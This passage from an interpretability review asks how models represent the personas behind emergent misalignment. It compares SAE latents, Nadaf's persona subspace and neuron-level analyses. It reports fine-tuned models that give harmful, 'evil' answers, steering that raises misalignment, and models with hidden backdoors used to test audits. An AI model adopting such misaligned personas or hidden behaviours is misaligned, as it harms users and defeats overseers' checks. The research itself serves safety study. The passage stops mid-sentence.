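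All these models learned from requests for advice and the replies to them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the shared direction persists when the format changes. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with an average of −0.04. In Qwen2.5 32B, just rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the similarity between the two resulting directions to 0.46.

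The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

So no single misalignment direction works for every fine-tuned model. Both directions could still lie in one subspace, with fine-tuning on advice moving the model to a different part of it than fine-tuning on code. That would have to be tested, since any two directions lie in some two-dimensional subspace.

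Li and colleagues also found that misaligned models behave worse on prompts that resemble their training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73. Models told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Fine-tuning therefore can't have moved the model to a single evil position that it keeps for every prompt. If a subspace is involved, the model's position in it must depend on the prompt.

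### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Mean differences taken from misaligned models don't show whether the direction existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for persona directions in Qwen2.5 14B before any fine-tuning on bad advice.

The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran the model over that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so any difference between the activations on them had to come from the prompt. This improves on ordinary persona vectors, where an evil character and a kind one write different text.

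Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of medicine, finance, sports and code. Each question gave a difference vector at each of 24 layers, for a total of 288 vectors per subject. For each subject, Nadaf kept the four perpendicular directions that captured most of these differences. These directions span a four-dimensional (rank-4) subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

To compare two such subspaces $U_a$ and $U_b$, Nadaf calculated

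$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{4}\lVert U_a^\top U_b \rVert_F^2 = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces, taken along the best-matched directions. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two four-dimensional subspaces have an overlap of 0.5 if they share two dimensions and are perpendicular in the other two, or if they are tilted by 45 degrees in all four.

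The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, which is 657 times the $4/5{,}120$ (about 0.0008) expected for random subspaces of this size. Overlap within the six pairs of subjects ranged from 0.479 to 0.545, so no single pair was responsible for the average.

However, the random comparison is a very weak baseline. Nadaf also built similar subspaces for topic and for writing style, the latter using contrasts such as formal and casual. The last column of the table compares eight-dimensional "cores", each combining the subspaces from all four subjects.

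| Contrast | Overlap between subjects | Overlap of its core with the persona core |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless or cautious writer | 0.513 | 1 |
| Writing style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| Random directions | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |

Even the topic subspaces overlap more than 580 times as much as random ones, so the factor of 657 is weak evidence of anything specific to personas.

Style overlaps between subjects even more than persona does, so the persona subspace may really be about style. Nadaf argues that this comparison is unfair, because formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code. A better test is whether the persona core lies inside the style core. Only 18% of the persona core does, below the 30% limit Nadaf set in advance. The two are therefore mostly distinct but not independent, since 18% is over 100 times the overlap expected by chance.

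### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf then tested whether the subspace matters for emergent misalignment, using a separate four-dimensional version at each of three layers. A model fine-tuned normally on narrow bad advice gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0% across all 83 groups of test prompts. Removing a random four-dimensional subspace instead left the rate at 27.5%.

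Adding to the original model's activations in the subspace had the opposite effect, raising misalignment from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the dose increased. At least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment.

This is stronger evidence than steering with latents that researchers selected because steering worked. Nadaf fixed the subspace before seeing any misaligned model, and both removing and adding it had the predicted effect. Removing it also stayed effective on a second pass through the training data, whereas misalignment returned on the second pass in the study that penalised latents. That comparison favours subspaces, but Nadaf removed the directions completely, while the penalty only discouraged the model from using the latents.

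Removing the subspace may have prevented more than broad misalignment, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give. Its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had hoped to keep the change within 5 percentage points. A model that cannot learn to give reckless advice in one subject has no such behaviour to generalise to others. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to play a bad character, or even any character, and did not run the test that would distinguish between these possibilities.

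The random control is also weaker than it looks, because it matches the persona subspace in number of dimensions but may carry much less of the model's normal activity. A fairer control would remove four directions that carry as much activity as the persona subspace but are unrelated to character.

The effect also depends on when the subspace is removed. Removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the model's misalignment. The rest may depend on directions outside the subspace, or this form of removal may be less effective.

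The persona subspace also overlaps with the assistant axis, with an average cosine similarity of 0.565, so removing the subspace might work only by disturbing the assistant. To test this, Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant axis before removing it. Misalignment still fell to 0.0%, so the assistant axis cannot be the only direction that matters.

All of this evidence comes from one author and one model. Nadaf points to a partial replication by Drake and Eberstadt, who removed a persona direction while fine-tuning Qwen models of other sizes. In one case misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and in another from 21.4% to 9.8%. But when they steered a 7B model away from the direction during training instead of removing it, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. They think training overcompensated for the steering.

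Neither of Nadaf's main results shows that the model needs all four dimensions. Nadaf removed all four at once, so one of them could account for the whole effect. The rise to 45.4% came from adding a particular vector to the activations, so it shows what one direction in the subspace can do. Nadaf's figures also suggest that the four directions are far from equal, since in each subject the strongest accounts for 43% to 50% of the total squared size of the differences.

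### How many dimensions characters occupy

If a model stores characters as positions in a space, fine-tuning could change the space itself or only move the assistant within it. A revised version of *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that the space itself changes. Costa and Vicente prompted Qwen3 235B to play 1,000 characters and recorded one activation vector per character at each layer. They did this for the original model, a version trained on insecure code and a version trained on secure code.

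They measured the number of dimensions with the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one principal component. With four equal variances, the ratio is 4. With variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1, it is $144/84$, or about 1.7, because most of the variation is along one direction. Shifting every character by the same amount does not change the ratio.

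In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points greater than the secure-code model's. This suggests characters become less distinct when a model becomes misaligned. But averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point. The final layers mostly prepare the next token, so the result may reflect how the model expresses characters more than how it represents them. There was also only one training run for each kind of code.

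### What the contrast and the rank decide

A subspace avoids some of the arbitrary choices in an SAE but introduces others. Nadaf's subspace comes from comparing reckless writers with cautious ones, so it captures one difference between characters rather than character in general. There is no reason to expect it to separate a pirate from a librarian.

The components PCA finds also depend on the list of characters. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) also applies PCA to personas, but its list includes refusal, frustration, Chinese and Indian culture, and writing in emoji or capitals. It interprets the first three components as the constraint a persona places on behaviour, how strongly the model adopts an identity, and linguistic style, none of which is obviously the assistant axis.

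The number of dimensions depends on a cut-off. Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 components to explain 70% of the variation, and a higher percentage would require more. Nadaf chose four dimensions for each subject and eight for the shared core before running the analysis. Choosing in advance prevents picking the number that gives the best result, but it isn't evidence that the model has four dimensions for each subject.

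PCA also assumes that the most important directions are the ones with the most variation. Suppose characters differ in hostility and humour, and the two are unrelated. If the analyst's list includes extreme villains but only mild comedians, hostility varies more and becomes the first component, while the opposite mix would put humour first. If both vary equally, the first component could be either one or any mixture of them. PCA can also produce orderly patterns from data that contain no such structure.

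Variation was misleading in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), which looked for directions for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The directions of greatest variation were similar for all the traits and seemed to contain no information about how strongly each was expressed. Directions fitted to predict the trait scores were much more distinct from one another.

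Because PCA ranks directions by variance, it is less likely to capture narrow units. Suppose a unit is active at strength 1 for three of Lu and colleagues' 275 roles and inactive for the rest. Its variance is $\frac{3}{275} \times \frac{272}{275}$, or about 0.011. A unit that is active for half the roles has a variance of 0.25, about 23 times as much. The narrow unit would probably fall in the 30% of variation that the low-dimensional description leaves out, even if the model relied on it completely for those three roles. SAE training rewards sparsity, which favours narrow units, so it is not surprising that SAE studies find specific features such as villains while PCA studies find broad axes.

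If latents are merely coordinates on a subspace of a few dimensions, and fine-tuning moves a model within that subspace, ten latents from it should be enough to describe the movement. This prediction has not held up well so far. Arditi and Chen's ten latents in Llama captured only a small part of the movement, although much of the rest may have nothing to do with character.

### Finding a privileged direction

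The subspace view would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if the model processed one direction in the subspace differently from the others. Finding the direction that best controls misalignment would not show this, because if misalignment changes smoothly across the subspace, some direction must change it fastest.

In the axis code for faces, a cell that seemed to represent Anna responded equally to a stranger at the same position on its axis. This suggests a better test, in which researchers compare characters that match along the proposed direction and differ elsewhere. Lu and colleagues report one such comparison for the assistant axis. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing demons give more harmful answers. The assistant axis measures something about both characters, but other directions must distinguish them.

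The axis does not seem to be precisely defined either. Lu and colleagues found that the first principal component worked as well for their interventions as the difference between the assistant and the other roles. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 in the middle layer, so they could be up to 45 degrees apart. That fits a subspace in which many nearby directions have similar effects, but steering harder can also compensate for a partly wrong direction.

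A more thorough test would take a subspace like Nadaf's and steer the model in several hundred directions spread evenly through it, all at the same strength. Researchers would score several behaviours, such as malice, sarcasm, deception and refusal to help. If the subspace is the unit, each behaviour should change gradually with the steering angle, and different behaviours should peak in different directions. If one direction is privileged, it should stand out across several behaviours at once. It might also have a threshold, with little effect below a certain strength and a sudden change of character above it, regardless of the model's position in the other dimensions.

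A second test uses ordinary text and no steering. If "villain" has its own direction, the model's activation along it should be near zero on most text and large on a small amount. Directions that mix "villain" with another property should show this pattern less clearly, because they also vary with that property. If activations had the same distribution along every direction in the subspace, this test would give no reason to prefer the villain direction.

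## The case that the real units are the model's neurons

A model's MLP layers have special directions, the neurons, while its residual stream does not. On the strongest version of this view, researchers should study those directions and stop constructing others. Training adjusted each neuron's weights to improve the model's predictions, and researchers can find the neurons without choosing a dictionary size, a sparsity penalty or a pair of contrasting prompts. On this view, if GPT-4o has a unit for toxic characters, it should be a neuron or a small group of neurons, and OpenAI's latent #10 is at best a copy of it.

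### What one neuron adds

In many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. Its activation is

$$a_n = \text{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x) \times (u_n \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after rescaling, and $g_n$ and $u_n$ are learned weights. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero, so the first reading works as a gate. The neuron then adds $a_n o_n$ to the residual stream, where $o_n$ is a fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The sign of the activation $a_n$ determines whether the neuron pushes the residual stream along $o_n$ or in the opposite direction, so researchers often interpret the two signs separately,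 as the neuron's two "poles".

The multiplication lets a neuron respond to a combination of inputs. In the earlier two-number model, the first number measured hostile wording and the second measured fictional dialogue. Suppose a neuron's gate receives the first number and its other input is the second. On the villain's speech at $(3, 4.5)$, SiLU turns 3 into about 2.86, and the activation is $2.86 \times 4.5 \approx 12.9$. The activation is zero on a hostile product review at $(7, 0)$ and on friendly dialogue at $(0, 4.5)$, so a model containing this neuron does treat hostile fictional dialogue as one thing. The SAE's villain latent is active on all three texts, with values of 5, 3.8 and 3.2.

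### Cars, dogs and "recursive generalization"

Most researchers stopped treating neurons as the model's units because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the best-known examples of such neurons, now thinks he misread them.

One example came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the model was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and this became the original illustration of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. He also argues that the neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises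 a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

The last layer of InceptionV1 was a harder case for this view, because almost none of its neurons could be interpreted. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. When he retrained the model with later design improvements but kept its size and data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

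This looks like feature splitting, but the boundaries depend on the model's size, not on an analyst's choice of dictionary. A larger model might still divide villains into narrower types, so a villain neuron in one model may have no counterpart in a larger one.

For neurons that still look mixed, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would think the uses were unrelated.

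In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier work rated neurons as much less interpretable. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and researchers on a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

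The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an analyst could call one topic or three. The same flexibility in defining a topic made the *Friends* explanation of the Aniston cell hard to refute. Cammarata warns against treating the figure as precise and says the reason things share a neuron matters more.

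If neurons are already this readable, a dictionary may add little. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises Cammarata as finding that SAEs mostly recover copies of existing neurons. Such copies should reappear when someone retrains the SAE with a new seed, since the neurons have not changed. But many latents do not reappear, which is hard to reconcile with copying as a general rule.

### What neurons do when they fire strongly

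*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. If neurons were bad units, they might have no identifiable role, respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or fire in ways a description could not predict.

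When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Neurons also seem hardest to interpret when their activations are weak, so much of the earlier research may have tried to explain activity that has little effect.

To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected. They grouped its firings by these connections and called each group a "mode". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. A Colorado neuron, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons, however, were genuinely polysemantic.

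AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because random text seldom contains what a neuron responds to, such as mentions of Colorado. The test of latent #10 against other kinds of jailbreak was harder because the wrong answers resembled the right ones. A more demanding test used the description to simulate a neuron's activity token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

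Shone and Dunlap start from a neuron's output instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name "John", but in both prompts the neuron pushes the model towards that word.

Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with a tool called the J-lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the J-lens as applying a Jacobian, a table of how small changes at one point affect later activations, and then the model's own final steps for turning activations into words. By this measure, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

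Their results on facts may be the closest guide to personas. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so no single neuron held the fact. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. A model could represent a villain the same way, with separate neurons for contempt, threats, boasting and illegal schemes but no neuron for the villain as a whole.

### Circuits made of neurons

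Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the advantage of SAEs in explaining behaviour with far fewer parts than neurons came largely from how researchers had made the comparison. This advantage is a common argument for SAEs, because an explanation that needs 50,000 neurons is not much use even if each one is readable.

They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". A circuit is a set of units meant to account for the model's choice of verb. To test one, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured how far the model still preferred the right verb:

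$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Each $m$ is how far the model scores the right verb above the wrong one when only those units keep their real activations. If this margin is 6 in the full model, 0 with every unit set to its average activation, and 5.7 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's units to their averages, which should eliminate the margin.

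Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, where each residual-stream coordinate combines contributions from every neuron in the layer. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each unit's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs. With both changes, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests.

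Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, whereas an SAE circuit may need an extra "error" unit that nobody can interpret. Neurons are therefore the safer choice when they and an SAE give equally small circuits.

Grammar is an easy case because one or two words determine the right answer. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to work out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the state, and steering them changed the answer. The question never names the state, so neurons can represent something the model has inferred. The model also has to infer a speaker's character.

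### Neurons in emergently misaligned models

In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap examine whether neurons are useful for safety work. They selected neurons based on the passages that activate them, their descriptions and their J-lens readings, without training anything. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

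They then compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This is simpler than comparing latents, because both models have the same list of neurons, whereas an SAE trained on one model may fit the other poorly. The test models included some that were emergently misaligned, some with hidden backdoors, and some that had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated outputs, which is called subliminal learning. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pre-training.

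The persona selection model predicts reuse, but the reused functions need not be characters. Training on bad medical advice could strengthen neurons for dismissing risks, giving orders and sounding certain. A model also needs these neurons to write harmless text, but together they might produce a convincing villain. To count as a persona unit, a neuron would have to respond to the same character across many topics and styles, and contribute to several of that character's habits.

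Earlier searches suggest that broad traits involve many neurons. *A Few Bad Neurons* reports using SAEs and simple classifiers to isolate the 3% of MLP neurons most predictive of sycophancy in two Gemma models. Retraining only those neurons matched or beat the best existing methods for reducing sycophancy. In a model with 600,000 neurons, 3% would be 18,000. Selecting a fixed fraction can't show that all of those neurons are needed, but the result gives no evidence of a single sycophancy neuron.

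*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that about 5% of neurons could restore over 90% of a model's safety performance. Many of these neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different patterns of activity in them. Examining the neurons one at a time would therefore miss the difference between a safe answer and a merely helpful one.

### How many neurons a token needs

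Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, it found how many neurons the model must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose.

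| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one token. This is a serious problem for explaining everything a model does, but less so for explaining a persona. The grammar circuit's 200 neurons include only those that distinguish a singular sentence from a plural one. Comparing a villain's answer with an assistant's answer to the same question would also exclude most of the 286,000. How many would remain is unknown, and a difference in character probably affects far more of the text than a plural noun does.

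The original 92.2% figure also somewhat overstates how few neurons the model needs. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but they also left a shared, always-on expert intact. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered that share to 12%.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the component that sends tokens to experts. If it sends an expert only legal text, every neuron in that expert will look selective for legal text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

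The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the neuron descriptions would still work on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Jailbreaks are the most important for personas because latent #10 is most active on them. A description that works on ordinary web text could easily fail on a prompt written to push the model out of its usual role.

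Others doubt that the neuron is the smallest unit. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) observe that a neuron with one coherent meaning tends to favour a few words very strongly. They search for rotations of a neuron's weights that sharpen this pattern, which splits the neuron into smaller parts without running the model on any text. If those parts are real, a neuron can be a mixture just as a latent can. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* makes the opposite complaint about AlexNet, an early image model. Principal components, which combine neurons, gave more complete and readable explanations than single neurons did. But Cammarata would expect an older architecture like AlexNet to be messy.

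The sharpest criticism is that this work may explain little. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. Even if researchers labelled every neuron, they would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

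### The neuron doctrine and the population doctrine

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which what an animal perceives should be explained at the level of single nerve cells. He suggested that the brain represents a scene with as few active cells as possible, and that each high-level cell stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. In his account, faster firing means greater certainty that the thing is present.

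Barlow thought that a complete perception would need several active cells, rather than a single grandmother cell. He called them "cardinal cells" to distinguish them from a single "pontifical" cell that represents everything. The readable neurons in language models fit this picture quite well. They respond to things like Colorado or the *Titanic*, and their strongest activations are the most informative. On Barlow's view, a character that takes a paragraph to describe should involve several such neurons.

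As electrodes improved and researchers could record many cells at once, another view became more popular. Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham called it the "population doctrine" in 2019, and it treats the joint activity of many cells as the basic unit of computation. One cell's response then reflects only part of a larger pattern, and may look confusing or misleadingly simple by itself. The neurons shared by safety and helpfulness are easier to understand this way.

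The two views of language models conflict less than they seem to. Each neuron could contribute something interpretable while the persona exists only in the combination, just as each word in a threat has a meaning but no single word is the threat. That would support the claim that neurons are interpretable but count against the claim that persona features are neurons.

The units that a decomposition finds can also match single cells. In 2021 Irina Higgins and colleagues, including Chang and Tsao, trained a β-VAE on pictures of faces. This network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from them, under a penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently. Some of these numbers, or units, came to represent recognisable properties, such as age or gender. The team then compared the units with face cells in macaques and found strong one-to-one matches,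 closer than those for the shape and appearance numbers that Chang and Tsao had used earlier. The activity of a few cells was enough for the network to reconstruct faces it had not seen.

The network had no access to the cells during training, so it could not have learned the match by copying them. The match is therefore better evidence than an SAE latent that resembles a neuron in the same model. However, the matching units represented dimensions of faces, and none represented a particular person. Similarly, latents in a language model might match neurons for hostility or sarcasm without any unit representing the villain persona.

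### Tracing a persona latent to its neurons

Neurons offer a way to test a persona latent that its training loss does not. The residual stream is a sum, so the value of a latent before its ReLU is also a sum, with one term for each earlier neuron:

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i = b_i + \sum_n a_n\,(w_i \cdot o_n) + \text{the rest}$$

The rest comes from the attention heads and the token's starting vector. Here $x$ is the residual stream itself, and the calculation has to include any rescaling that the SAE applies. Researchers can then see exactly which neurons activate the latent.

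The villain latent had an encoder row of $(0.6, 0.8)$, an offset of $-0.4$ and a value of 5 at $(3, 4.5)$. Two quite different models could produce that activation.

| What the neurons add | Contribution to the latent |
|---|---|
| A hostility neuron adds $(3, 0)$ and a dialogue neuron adds $(0, 4.5)$ | $1.8 + 3.6 - 0.4 = 5$ |
| A villain neuron adds $(3, 4)$ and a dialogue neuron adds $(0, 0.5)$ | $5 + 0.4 - 0.4 = 5$ |

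The SAE receives the same input in both cases, so it produces the same latent. In the first model, the latent is just the combined output of two ordinary neurons, but in the second it is close to a copy of a villain neuron. One passage isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because different neurons may activate the latent in novels, jailbreaks and news reports. A true copy should depend on the same neuron in all of them.

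Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to test this on. Arditi and Chen found an "evil persona" latent in it, and both the circuit study and the work on neuron outputs used versions of the same model. Researchers could fine-tune it on bad medical advice, list the neurons that contribute most to the latent, and ablate them one at a time and then together. If one neuron accounts for most of the latent and most of the misalignment, across many topics, the persona latent has a counterpart that exists without the SAE. If hundreds of neurons each contribute a little, and their descriptions concern insults, crimes or medical risks, the latent is a summary of them.

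A summary can still be something the model uses. The gates of later neurons might respond only to the total, regardless of which neurons produced it. In that case, the villain direction that hundreds of neurons write to is a real unit, even though no single neuron matches it. To check, researchers could change the mixture of contributing neurons while keeping the latent's value fixed. If later neurons respond the same way, they are using the total. If their response changes with the mixture, the model is using the individual contributions. Attention heads need the same test, since Haseeb and Tahir traced much of the misalignment in their Qwen models to a few heads.

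## Do the same features return when the decomposition is repeated?

Unlike a neuron, a latent may disappear when someone retrains the SAE from a new seed. If the toxic persona latent that OpenAI found did not appear with another seed, it would be hard to call it a part of GPT-4o.

### Matching latents between dictionaries

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 10 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 10 in another. Researchers therefore match latents by their decoder vectors, usually with the 0.7 threshold described earlier.

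Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They pair the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared only if both pairings match it with the same latent, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared only 42% of their latents, even though both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The similarities between latents fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of fairly unrelated pairs, so most of the unshared latents were not close to matching. The 30% overlap reported earlier comes from Llama 3 8B and a dictionary four times as large.

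The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. The trend fitted a curve that levels off above zero, so each new dictionary may add latents found in no other, even when the collection is already large.

Many of these one-off latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it would be active. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. A clear label like "toxic persona" is therefore poor evidence that a latent would return if the decomposition were repeated.

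Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active per token, and rose with longer training. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o is 16 times the size of the one for Llama, so its overlap might be lower, but the models are too different to justify extrapolating that far. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so researchers can't use it for this test.

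Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same latents either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents met Paulo and Belrose's rule when compared with those of the larger run. For an SAE trained on 50 million tokens, the figure was 29%.

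### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Comparing two or three SAEs can show that some latents fail to return, but not which ones fail reliably. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the middle of GPT-2's residual stream, using the same data in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match.

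The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is also the expected share of latents that would reappear in a single new dictionary, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The gap probably has several causes, including the different model, the smaller dictionary and the lack of a condition on the encoder.

Individual latents varied widely around the average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell in between, many of them close to 95%.

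| | Almost always return | Almost never return |
|---|---|---|
| Share of latents | 52% | 10% |
| Share of tokens on which the average latent is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

The unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, for example to words that begin with "Tor" or medical terms that contain "br" followed by "o". Stable ones more often respond to meaning or use. They include latents for words about peace and calm, phrases like "as described above", and descriptions of characters and their roles in stories or films. Given only the descriptions of the latents, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time.

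Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the stable and unstable latents matter by deleting random sets of them from the reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, because the unstable ones are active less often. Deleting the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. These results are averages over random sets, though, so a few unstable latents could be important.

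Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The share also varied a lot between models, at 1.3% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 47% in one layer of Pythia 160M with a dictionary of 65,536 latents.

### Three directions in a plane

Individual unstable latents do not return from one SAE to another, but their decoder vectors lie in the same region, which would not be expected if they were pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions among the unstable latents of one SAE also closely described the unstable latents of other SAEs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one dictionary worked about as well in another.

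A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the characters in a model vary within a plane, and one SAE covers that plane with three decoder vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

An analyst reads the texts that activate them and calls them "menacing", "mocking" and "pompous". Another seed produces the same three vectors turned by 60 degrees. Each now lies halfway between two of the old ones, and the analyst calls them "gleeful sadist", "snob" and "tyrant". The cosine similarities are:

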